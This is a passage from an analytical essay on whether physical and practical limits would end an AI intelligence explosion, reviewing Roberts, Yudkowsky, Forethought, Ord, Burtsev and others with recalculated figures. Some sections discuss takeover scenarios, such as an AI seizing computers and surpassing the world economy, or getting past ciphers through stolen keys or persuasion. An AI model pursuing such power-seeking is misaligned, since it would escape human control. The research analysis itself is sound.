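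This dispute matters less for computing than for economics, because physics limits how fast a given amount of matter and energy can change state. No law of physics sets how much value an atom can support, so Karnofsky has to rely on a judgement about what is plausible. His arithmetic is therefore more convincing as an argument about computers than as the argument about wealth that he intended.

### What past growth can show

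Earlier growth trends offer another argument for a ceiling. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a student project at Stanford, reports the physicist Theodore Modis's claim that many trends that first look exponential turn out to follow an S-shaped logistic curve. His examples include world population and oil production. The project also quotes Gordon Moore, whose observation about the doubling of transistors became the standard example of exponential progress. In 2005 Moore said the trend could not continue for ever because of "the nature of exponentials".

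S-curves are good evidence that exponential growth ends, but weak evidence of when. When a logistic curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only 1%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. Someone fitting a curve at that point could not tell whether the ceiling was a hundred or a million times the present level. Modis's own examples, population and oil production, illustrate the difficulty, because both have risen since 2010.

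### How many processors would make a black hole

In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, the physicist and AI researcher Dan Roberts argues against scenarios in which an AI has unlimited computing power and can therefore do almost anything. He says that machines that design better machines may improve exponentially, but that the cycle must stop because "there's no such thing as unbounded computation".

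Roberts begins with limits that would apply much sooner than the ultimate one. When he wrote, around 2023, a supercomputer able to train a leading language model cost about $100 million. If each generation cost ten times as much as the last, the fifth from then would cost $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output. He expected silicon transistors to shrink by only another factor of four before heat caused errors. Power was also a problem, since a million servers with eight graphics processors (GPUs) each would draw about 10 gigawatts, as much as New York City on a hot summer day. Signals also take longer to cross a larger data centre. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Anders Sandberg, 1999) likewise lists component size, component speed and communication delay among the constraints on very large computers.

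Roberts argues that even if engineers overcame all these difficulties, the machine would collapse into a black hole once it contained about 10³⁷ GPUs, because the mass of a collection of equally dense objects grows faster than its radius.

His figures can be checked from his own inputs. One eight-GPU server weighs 130 kilograms and takes up 0.15 cubic metres, so its density is 867 kilograms per cubic metre, slightly less than that of water. For that density, the formula for the largest sphere of constant density gives a radius of 4.3 × 10¹¹ metres, or 2.9 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The sphere would have a mass of 2.9 × 10³⁸ kilograms and contain 2.2 × 10³⁶ servers, or 1.8 × 10³⁷ GPUs. The essay gives the total as 10³⁷ servers in one place and 10³⁷ GPUs in another, and his inputs fit the GPU figure.

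The figure is therefore right to an order of magnitude, but the mass is about 146 million times that of the Sun. All the matter in the solar system apart from the Sun would make only about 1.7 × 10²⁶ GPUs, a hundred billion times too few, so no one building within a single solar system would come near this limit.

Energy would run short much sooner. Each of Roberts's servers uses about 10 kilowatts, and the Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. All of that output would power about 3.8 × 10²² servers, with a total mass of 5 × 10²⁴ kilograms, which is less than the mass of the Earth. In the earlier illustration, sunlight would run out after 49 doublings and the planets only after 58, unless the builders found another source of power or made each kilogram of hardware use less power. The collapse calculation proves that a ceiling exists even for builders with a galaxy's worth of material, but it doesn't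 identify the limit that would stop a real machine.

Roberts thinks physical limits matter to someone who imagines AI as an infinitely powerful god, but he doubts that they matter in practice to someone who thinks of it as a technology, even an extraordinarily powerful one. He also asks whether any of the feared abilities would be possible with 10³⁷ GPUs but not with 10³⁶, and says he doesn't know for some of them.

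### A theorem against infinite growth

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* tries to turn physical limits into a proof. It asks when capability, I, could reach infinity at a finite date, and starts from the inequality

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t).

Here φ(t) is the rate at which a facility can turn processing into improvement. It cannot exceed the lowest of three limits, set by power and cooling, by input and output, and by memory access. Φ(I) is how much a system's existing capability multiplies the benefit it gets from that processing.

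Dividing by Φ(I) and adding up the changes from time 0 to time t gives

∫ dI/Φ(I) ≤ ∫ φ(t) dt,

where the integral on the left runs from the initial capability I₀ to the level at time t. If power is finite, the temperature stays above absolute zero and each bit processed yields only a limited gain, the right-hand side is finite at every finite date. Now suppose that the left-hand side would have to become infinite for capability to do so. Mathematicians call this the Osgood condition. If it holds, capability cannot reach infinity at any finite date.

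The proof is sound, but physical limits justify only one of its two assumptions. They can bound the power supply, but they don't guarantee the Osgood condition, which depends on how Φ grows with I. If Φ is proportional to I, the left-hand side is proportional to ln(I/I₀), which grows without limit, so the condition holds. If Φ equals I², the integral to infinity is only 1/I₀, so the condition fails. With a constant φ, the inequality then allows infinite capability at time 1/(φI₀), even though the power supply never increases. The paper itself states that sufficiently strong feedback from better algorithms would cause a blow-up "even with frozen resources".

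So the conclusion depends on how capability feeds back into further improvement, and the paper assumes the Osgood condition for that feedback instead of deriving it from physics. Chalmers fills much the same gap with his proportionality thesis, which assumes that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Infinite capability on a finite machine is implausible for a simpler reason that doesn't depend on the theorem. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, and on any given test one of them must score at least as well as all the others.

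The paper's measure of capability creates a further difficulty. For each of a set of benchmark tasks, it compares the system's error L with the lowest achievable error, L*. Capability is the weighted average of −ln(L/L*), adjusted to be zero at a reference date. If L* really is the lowest achievable error, this measure has a maximum. On a single task where the error was 20% at the reference date and cannot fall below 2%, capability can never exceed ln 10, or about 2.3. This ceiling comes from the test and would remain even with unlimited power.

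Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out only infinite growth by a finite date. With constant φ and Φ proportional to I, the inequality allows capability to keep doubling at regular intervals indefinitely. With Φ constant, it allows capability to rise by the same amount every year indefinitely. Capability need not level off in either case. Showing that it must would require an upper limit on capability itself, but the paper's bounds on power, heat and bandwidth limit only the rate of improvement.

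### From a ceiling to a settled state

The case for a ceiling on the rate of computation is strong. The only forecast about technology it needs is that computers will keep obeying the known laws of physics, and large errors in the inputs hardly change the number of doublings needed to reach the ceiling. The ceiling's height is less certain. It depends on how much matter is "accessible", which Hutter allows to mean the matter on Earth, in the galaxy or in the universe, and the galaxy has about 5 × 10¹⁷ times the mass of the Earth. How much each kilogram could compute is even more uncertain, because it depends on how well future machines can correct errors and avoid erasing bits.

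The main proponents also do not show that a civilisation would settle once it reached the ceiling. Hutter thinks a virtual society with fixed computing resources could still go through sudden upheavals or collapse. Karnofsky lists collapse alongside stagnation and explosion as possible futures for the economy, and a global catastrophe could cause a collapse long before any physical limit applied.

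Running out of fuel could also reduce computing power. Suppose, as an artificial example, that half the mass of the planets became servers like Roberts's and the other half were hydrogen to power them by nuclear fusion. At full power, the hydrogen would last about 260,000 years. After that, all the Sun's light could keep only about one in 270 of the servers running.

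## The view that the limit is too distant to restrain the explosion

Several defenders of the intelligence explosion accept that physics sets a limit but argue that it hardly matters, because machines could do nearly everything people hope for or fear from them while still far below it. On this view, the distance between present capability and the limit matters most, and the main difficulty is estimating it.

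### Limits far above the human level

Chalmers considers the objection that people are already at or near the upper limit of possible intelligence. He sees little reason to think so, and argues that it would be surprising if evolution had come close to that limit so recently.

A weaker version of the objection is that better minds are possible but can't be reached from minds like ours through a series of small improvements, just as someone who only walks uphill can get stuck on a low summit. Chalmers replies that the design of a mind can vary in an enormous number of ways, which makes a dead end less likely. Designers can also skip the small steps and go straight to a promising design that is quite different from the current one.

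His argument needs much less than unlimited growth. He defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Suppose that this takes a hundredfold increase on some suitable measure. If each generation of machines multiplies intelligence by δ, the number of generations needed is

n = ln 100 / ln δ,

rounded up, which is 49 for gains of 10% and 12 for gains of 50%. Gains in intelligence have to bring proportionate gains in design ability for only that many generations. A ceiling a thousand times above the human level would make no difference.

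This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a finite ceiling refutes the argument, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is that high. Chalmers argues only that a ceiling near the human level would be a coincidence.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, offers more direct evidence of what he calls "visible headroom" above the human level. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps, however many neurons work in parallel. A processor of 2013 could perform about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day. By comparison, a conversation that ran without a break for 150,000 years, at one sentence every five seconds, would contain only about 10¹² sentences.

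Yudkowsky also draws on psychology. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and many fail simple logic puzzles. Programmers work with brains that evolved for making bows and outwitting other people. He concludes that the brain's algorithms are no closer to the best possible software than its neurons are to the physical limits of hardware. His examples are most convincing for tasks that evolution never selected for, and are weaker evidence about abilities that mattered throughout human evolution, such as judging other people's intentions.

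Yudkowsky also warns against limits that follow only from a choice of definition. He criticises one that equates self-improvement with an increase in the Kolmogorov complexity of an isolated program (the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it). On that definition, improvement can grow no faster than the logarithm of time. But a machine could invent powerful technology without improving in this sense, though it could not predict very much of the Busy Beaver sequence, which grows faster than any sequence a program can compute. A civilisation that spanned a galaxy probably couldn't do so either, and Yudkowsky calls such limits "not very limiting".

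In his scenario, an AI improves its own software and acquires whatever extra computers it can, until it is capable enough to design molecular machines that build further machines. He accepts that improvements to the code will eventually reach a ceiling, but he thinks that by then the AI would be more powerful than the rest of the world economy, and what happened next would depend mainly on its preferences. In his view, how much further it could grow is mostly irrelevant to present policy.

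The threshold may be harder to reach than he supposed. He expected molecular technology to follow soon after an AI could predict how proteins fold. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of many proteins accurately since 2020, but no molecular factories have followed. This is evidence against that particular route, but only weak evidence about how far physics would allow machines to go.

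Yudkowsky adds that the known laws of physics may be incomplete. A superintelligent machine would look for gaps in them and use only the helpful ones, so unknown physics would tend to raise its limits. As evidence against this, he notes that physicists since the nineteenth century have discovered new restrictions, including the speed of light, and that if anyone could travel faster than light, it would be harder to explain why no visitors have reached us. He admits that an appeal to unknown possibilities seems impossible to defeat, which he considers a fault. The case for a distant limit doesn't need this appeal, because known physics already leaves a lot of room for growth.

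*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues that some nearer obstacles are also unlikely to be significant. It responds to Anders Sandberg's list of possible bottlenecks, which includes hardware, bandwidth and delays due to the speed of light.

### An estimate in orders of magnitude

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) try to quantify the distance to the limit. They measure it in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

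They consider three ways AI could speed up its own development. It could write better AI software, design better chips, or direct robots that build more chips. They estimate how far each could go before reaching physical limits, leaving aside human constraints such as regulation.

The software estimate compares the computation used in machine learning and human learning, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A person's learning over a lifetime takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. The machine figure is for OpenAI's GPT-6, which did not yet exist, and assumes that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 would match the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. On that assumption, training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP. If each operation were as useful to GPT-6 as to a brain, GPT-6 would need 100,000 times as much computation as a person, which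 leaves room for five orders of magnitude of improvement.

They then allow another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning. People spend little of their time in focused study and could learn from much better material. Brains also evolved under biological constraints that don't apply to computers. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

They measure chip technology in FLOP per joule. They cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that existing kinds of chip could improve about 200-fold, or roughly two orders of magnitude. Different technology could improve on that, up to Landauer's limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one loses 8 bits, and they allow about 2 more for intermediate steps. At 10 erasures per operation, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.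 They put the chips of early 2025 at about 10¹³, which leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, which they report as about 6.

For chip production, the limiting resource is energy. By one estimate, AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, a gain of about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output from space would add about nine more.

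These estimates set the limits of three kinds of intelligence explosion. In a software explosion, AI sustains accelerating progress by improving software alone. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI to design better chips. A full-stack explosion needs both kinds of improvement and many more chips.

| Kind of explosion | Sum of the estimates | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 13 |
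| AI-technology | 13 + 6 | 19 |
| Full-stack, with energy captured on Earth | 13 + 6 + 5 | 24 |
| Full-stack, with all the Sun's output | 13 + 6 + 5 + 9 | 33 |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published a month later, is inconsistent about the software figure. Its summary gives 13 orders of magnitude, but its main text adds 5 and 7 to get 12, which makes the totals 12, 18, 23 and 32. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. If software could contribute between 9 and 17 orders of magnitude, the largest total could be between 29 and 37.

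The later paper also translates these figures into capability. It reports that in recent years a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced one advance as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relationship held throughout, 33 orders of magnitude would amount to eleven such advances. The paper gives only two examples, GPT-2 to GPT-3 and GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the projection goes far beyond its evidence.

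### Recomputing the physical terms

The estimate for chip technology is slightly low. Nvidia rated the B200, one of its leading AI chips when the research note appeared, at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second at 1,000 watts, or 4.5 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. The note's figure of 10¹³ is closer to what the chip achieves with four-bit numbers. At 300 K, Landauer's limit allows 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule if each operation erases 10 bits, so the gap is 6.9 orders of magnitude. Each later doubling of chip efficiency narrows it by 0.3 orders of magnitude.

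Epoch's 200-fold improvement would cover only 2.3 of those 6.9 orders of magnitude. The rest would require technology that nobody has yet developed.

A rough calculation supports the estimate for energy on Earth. World electricity use averages about 3.5 terawatts, so AI's assumed share of 0.1–0.3% was between 3.5 and 10 gigawatts. Solar panels with 20% efficiency covering all the land on Earth would supply about 5,400 terawatts. If AI's share of that supply were a hundred times larger, it would have about 150,000 times the power it was using, an increase of 5.2 orders of magnitude. Covering all the land is unrealistic, but covering a hundredth of it would still allow an increase of more than three orders of magnitude.

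The note underestimates how much AI's power supply could grow if AI used the Sun's whole output. That output is about 10¹⁴ times the world's electricity use. If AI's share also rose a hundredfold, its power supply could grow by 16 orders of magnitude rather than the note's 14. Rounding explains part of the difference. Another part seems to arise because the note starts from AI's share of electricity but scales up the economy's total energy supply, which is nearly six times larger. Chip technology and energy together then allow about 23 orders of magnitude of growth instead of 20. AI has probably used up some of this room since early 2025, but even a tenfold increase in its power use would account for only one order of magnitude.

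Machines that used all the Sun's output would also have to get rid of the heat. A shell around the Sun at 300 K would need a radius about 1.7 times that of the Earth's orbit to radiate it all from its outer surface. The assumption of room-temperature chips is therefore at least compatible with the assumption about energy, though the structure would be enormous.

Physics might allow an even higher ceiling than this. At Landauer's limit, the Sun's whole output would support about 10⁴⁶ FLOP a second. Lloyd's one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" would in principle perform about 40,000 times as many operations. The solar estimate is much lower because it assumes machines that erase bits and draw their power from one star. Davidson and colleagues mention that reversible computers could exceed it.

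### How secure the software estimate is

The software figure depends on an assumption about one model and a rough comparison with people, not on a law of physics. It accounts for all the room for growth in a software explosion and 13 of the 33 orders of magnitude in the largest total.

The figure of 10²⁹ FLOP for GPT-6 is extrapolated from earlier models. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, that much computation would take the full output of a one-gigawatt power station for nearly four months, even if the chips always ran at their rated speed. If the true figure were 10²⁷, the same method would give 11 orders of magnitude for software instead of 13.

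The comparison with human learning is also uncertain. The 10²⁴ FLOP cover one person's lifetime but not the evolution that gave the brain much of its structure. An artificial network that starts from random settings has to acquire any comparable structure during training. A large model also learns many things that no single person knows, so some of the extra computation may go toward that knowledge. For both reasons, part of the apparent inefficiency may be impossible to remove.

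The first five orders of magnitude have some support because the brain is a working example of more efficient learning. The other eight have no comparable support and come from a judgement, based on then unpublished work by Davidson, about how much better than a brain a learning system could be. The true limit could also be higher, since the estimate covers training efficiency but no other software improvements.

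### Why a distant ceiling barely delays growth

Explosive growth hardly slows down until it is close to a distant ceiling, provided that the ceiling has little effect from far away. Suppose that capability A follows

dA/dt = A²(1 − A/K),

where time is in years, A starts at 1 and the ceiling K is a million. Without the ceiling, the equation would be dA/dt = A². Its solution, A = 1/(1 − t), becomes infinite after exactly one year and passes half a million about one minute before that.

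With the ceiling, the time taken to reach a given A is

t = 1 − 1/A + (1/K)[ln A − ln(1 − A/K) + ln(1 − 1/K)].

The 1/K term is the delay that the ceiling causes. At A = K/2 it equals ln(K − 1)/K, or 13.8 millionths of a year, so growth reaches half the ceiling about seven minutes later than it would with no ceiling. It reaches 99% of the ceiling three minutes after that. Until the last day of the year, the curves with and without the ceiling differ by less than 1%.

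A nearer ceiling would delay growth more. If K were 1,000, growth would reach half the ceiling two and a half days later than it would with no ceiling, and if K were 10, it would be 80 days later. If growth were exponential apart from the ceiling, so that dA/dt = A(1 − A/K), the delay would be about one doubling time for any large K.

The result also depends on how the ceiling slows growth. In the equation, the factor 1 − A/K stays close to 1 until A is a substantial fraction of K. Replacing it with 1 − (A/K)^0.1 leaves the ceiling at a million but makes growth a quarter slower from the start. The delay in reaching half the ceiling rises from seven minutes to nearly five months. So a distant ceiling can still slow growth long before growth reaches it.

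A limit far above current capabilities could also be reached quickly. Davidson and colleagues report that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would take 33 years to grow by 33 orders of magnitude. They think effective compute could conceivably double every day eventually, and the same growth would then take 110 days. People who think growth must stop at a physical limit and people who think the limit is too distant to restrain it can therefore both expect growth to stop soon after it becomes explosive, but still disagree about whether the limit matters to anyone living through the explosion.

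The paper cites fruit flies as evidence that physical production could double so quickly. They can develop from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so in favourable conditions a population, including its brains, might double about once a day. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that machines may not be able to make general-purpose chips as fast as flies make brains. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also predicts that fully automated production will reach a point where it can't build physical objects any faster. Physics would then limit the speed of growth as well as its final level.

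Nearer limits could interrupt growth even if the final one is distant. Training a leading model takes about three months, making a new stock of chips takes many months, and building chip factories takes years. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude. Growth then continues more slowly while AI improves chips and expands production, and later becomes extremely fast. Assuming no human bottlenecks, they think a software explosion has about a 50% chance of accelerating, compared with 75% for an AI-technology explosion and 90% for a full-stack one. Much of their confidence in an eventual explosion therefore depends on industries that take years to expand.

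### What a distant ceiling still rules out

Even a very distant limit refutes arguments that depend on a superintelligence being able to do anything, as Roberts argues in his essay for the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital.

For example, suppose a machine tries to break a cipher by testing every possible 256-bit key, of which there are about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. If it used all the Sun's output and erased only one bit per key, Landauer's limit at 300 K would allow it to test about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ keys a second. Testing them all would take nearly 3 × 10²² years, about two trillion times the age of the universe. At the same rate, it could test every 128-bit key in a few billionths of a second.

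Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of finding it by trying every possible key, so an increase of 33 orders of magnitude in effective compute would extend the longest key a machine could find by only about 110 bits. The same is true of any method that requires checking every combination of many independent choices, such as planning by simulating every possible future. An argument that assumes a machine could do this is wrong, however intelligent the machine is.

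But few of the powers that people hope for or fear from AI require an exhaustive search. An intruder can get past a strong cipher by finding a flaw in the software that uses it, stealing the key or persuading someone to hand it over. Yudkowsky warns that we can't reliably set bounds on what an agent more intelligent than us can do. A limit on computation can rule out one method, but a more intelligent machine might achieve the same goal by another.

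## The view that growth would level off before reaching physical limits

An intelligence explosion could also end for reasons that have little to do with fundamental physics. The machines might reach the limits of one kind of chip or training method, run short of data, or have to wait years for new power stations. On this view, growth may never approach the maximum set by physics, so nobody could work out the end state from physical law alone.

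The most detailed support for this view comes from Ord's August 2026 paper. He asks what would make growth explosive and what would end it. Several of the endings he considers come well before any physical limit, though he doesn't predict that growth will stall early.

### When growth becomes infinite

Ord begins with the growth law dA/dt = f(A), where A is some measure of capability and f(A) is how fast capability improves when it is at level A. Economists usually assume that f(A) = kA^r. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, growth is slower but never stops. With r = ½, for example, A eventually grows with the square of time. If r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity in finite time.

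In recent economic models, r follows from how research works. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and let A be the efficiency of its software. Doubling A doubles the amount of research the chips can do, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. λ is at most 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. But doubling A also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Together these effects give r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is explosive if λ is greater than β.

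The theorem against infinite growth assumed the Osgood condition, which determines, for any growth law, whether A becomes infinite at a finite date. A small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). If these times add up to infinity, A does not become infinite at any finite date.

A quantity can grow faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord's main example is f(A) = A ln A, which could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number. He also imagines a capability measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months.

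### Improvement in rounds

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but real feedback takes time. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. In AI development, a step can take months or years.

In rounds, the growth law becomes

next A = A + f(A).

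If each round adds f(A) = A² to A, and A starts at 1, it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and then about 10¹³. A grows extremely fast but stays finite after any finite number of rounds. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If each round takes one unit, A has only reached 2 by then in the round-by-round version.

Ord proves that growth in rounds reaches infinity at a finite date only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains from them add up to infinity. Rounds that take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on shrink too slowly to meet the first condition, because their total length grows without limit. Rounds that take 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 years and so on meet it, since they add up to about 1.64 years.

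In Solomonoff's speed explosion, successive doublings of computing speed take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on. The table compares this case with one in which every doubling takes 2 years, and one in which the doubling time halves each time but never falls below a month.

| Length of each round | Time to grow about 1,000-fold | About a million-fold | About a billion-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 years | 20 years | 40 years | 60 years |
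| Halves every time | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| Halves, but never below 1 month | 4.3 years | 5.1 years | 6.0 years |

With a minimum generation time of one month, speed never becomes infinite, and growth settles into an exponential with one doubling a month. But growing a billion-fold takes only two years longer than with no minimum. The minimum therefore limits how fast capability can grow, and something else has to limit how high it can go.

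Whether growth would eventually become infinite is also a poor guide to how fast it is early on, as one of Ord's comparisons shows. In one process, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, it takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second reaches infinity in a finite time. If both start from A = 1, the first produces a number with 620 digits in just over two years, while the second has reached about 3. The second is only at about 500 after a century, and goes to infinity about seven months later. Any real ceiling would stop the first process long before the second grew large.

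### Why rounds have a minimum length

Ord argues that the shortest feedback loops in AI development affect only a small part of it. An AI agent might take only seconds to redesign the software that manages its prompts and tools, but the improvements soon run out if the underlying model stays the same. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to the process that prints the most advanced chips could take decades. AI could shorten each of these loops, but he expects each to have a minimum length.

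This is a judgement about engineering, since his theorem doesn't establish that a minimum exists. It is plausible because a new chip must go through a factory and a new model must be trained and tested. Faster machines could shorten each step without removing it.

### The ceilings on Ord's list

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could end growth. One is a limit on intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game to an opponent with a large enough advantage, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system. Another is the maximum intelligence that a given amount of resources can support. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.

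The other four could apply much sooner. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the computing power it has. Training data may lack information about many subjects, especially those where people find their knowledge hard to put into words. Growth could also stall because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

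Only the limit on intelligence per unit of resources resembles the ceiling in the argument from physics.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe another way growth could stop early. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. The growth spurt would end once the other process used nearly all the computing power. Some components also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed.

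### From acceleration to plateau

Ord extends the logistic equation to other growth laws by subtracting a general damping term:

dA/dt = f(A) − g(A).

A levels off when g(A) grows to equal f(A). One option he suggests is g(A) = f(A)²/K, which makes A level off when f(A) = K. For example, if f(A) = A² and K is a million, A levels off at 1,000.

Growth could slow because a system runs out of possible improvements as it approaches perfection. It could also slow because the system becomes harder to manage as it gets larger and more complicated, in which case growth might stop well short of the best possible design.

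Diminishing returns alone don't necessarily make growth level off. In the usual economic models, research becomes harder as A rises but never impossible, so growth slows without stopping. Ord attributes this to the simple formulas that economists choose. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from Interconnects, predicts that friction will keep AI progress closer to linear than exponential, partly because adding computing power and AI agents leads to more repeated work. But linear growth has no upper limit either, so this friction explains a slower explosion better than a plateau.

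Ord finds it quite plausible that growth would go through four phases. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens each round, so the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally the damping takes effect and capability levels off.

He points out that an explosion might stop far below the limits of intelligence, so explosions might not all end at the same level. Suppose two civilisations have identical planets and physical laws, but one builds its AI from silicon neural networks and the other finds a better kind of hardware early on. Their explosions could end at very different levels of intelligence. Within one civilisation, rivals could narrow such gaps by copying one another's designs. But whatever emerges from an explosion need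 not be perfectly rational or know everything.

### Waiting for power and data centres

A model published in September 2026 examines how the time needed to build things could restrain growth. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for improvements in AI:

R = χa/σ.

Here, a is how strongly a gain in capability raises the productivity of further AI research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is greater than 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. The extra capability can grow at most R-fold in each cycle, however fast research goes, so the length of a cycle limits the speed of an explosion here too.

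Within one research paradigm, the model gives capability x a limit X. In the main version, σ = 2/(X − x), so progress becomes very hard as x approaches X. R then falls towards zero, and the explosion dies out. Stronger feedback brings capability close to X sooner but doesn't raise X. With X set to 1, Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broad human-level ability, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Capability reaches these levels after 24 and 96 years without feedback, and after 4.5 and 4.95 years with the strongest feedback he considers.

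These dates assume there are always enough computers. Burtsev then supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, while power stations and data centres allow the supply to grow by 28% a year. In a scenario with fairly weak feedback, better software alone would take AI from AGI to superintelligence in 11.8 years, during which the supply would grow about 19-fold. If builders began with eight times the computing power that AGI requires, they would have enough by then. If they began with only twice as much, they would need nearly four more years of construction.

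Faster software progress makes construction more important. In the scenario with the strongest feedback, the software for superintelligence is ready about five months after AGI. On the same assumptions, even builders who started with eight times the computing power AGI needs would wait about ten years for the rest of the computing power superintelligence needs.

Burtsev stresses that all these numbers are illustrations, and the growth rate for computing power looks low. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the ten-year wait would fall to about two years. Computing power also keeps growing in Burtsev's model, so a shortage delays superintelligence but doesn't prevent it.

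Construction would cause a lasting plateau only if it stopped, which could happen for reasons other than physics. In the United States, local opposition ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### Learning only from one's own output

Growth could also stall for lack of information, even with unlimited hardware. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a model whose successor learns only to imitate its output. Let Q be the probabilities that the old model gives to different outputs, and R the probabilities that the new one gives them. The new model's average error on its training data is

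H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

The first term depends only on the old model. The second measures the difference between the two models and is zero only when they are identical. Perfect training therefore produces an exact copy of the old model, with no improvement.

Imperfect training can make matters worse. If each generation learns from a limited number of samples, rare outputs may be missing from them and will then disappear for good. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the probability that two randomly chosen outputs differ. In their simplified model, each generation trained on N samples loses on average 1/N of its diversity, until eventually only one output remains. With 1,000 samples, half the diversity is gone after about 693 generations.

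Mixing in outside data can prevent this even if its share shrinks towards zero, provided it doesn't shrink too quickly. Ignoring sampling errors, if the share of outside data in successive generations is ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the initial difference between the model and the outside world eventually disappears. If the share is ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the difference remains permanently. Zenil and colleagues use this result to correct the stronger claim that the share of outside data must never fall below some fixed level.

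Their result applies only to models that imitate themselves. A chess program can generate all its own games and still improve, because the rules determine who won. A proof checker can reject a faulty proof, and timing a new program shows whether it runs faster. Progress is harder to check in open-ended science, where researchers may have to invent the tests as well as the theories.

Existing research fits this pattern. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed external standard. Results were strongest with formal tools such as proof checkers and weakest when models judged their own work. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models revising their own text often stop improving after a few rounds, and concludes that current self-improvement "consistently saturates".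 This is good evidence that particular methods can produce only limited improvement, but much weaker evidence that a company would stall if it combined those methods with experiments, outside data and human judgement.

### Whether AI research now accelerates itself

AI already helps with AI research, but the help may be too weak to start an explosion. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI is speeding up the company's own AI development, but no system can yet design and develop its successor without people. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strong this feedback is. They ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating without any increase in human labour or computing power. Their answer is that the product of three quantities must be greater than 1:

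- the percentage gain in software efficiency from 1% more research effort, allowing for the fact that ideas become harder to find
- the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more AI capability
- the percentage gain in AI capability from 1% more efficient software.

They take the first quantity to be 1, because both software efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and treat each point as a fixed proportional gain in capability. On this scale, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if a gain of 4.5 points doubled research effort, which means each point would have to raise effort by roughly 15%.

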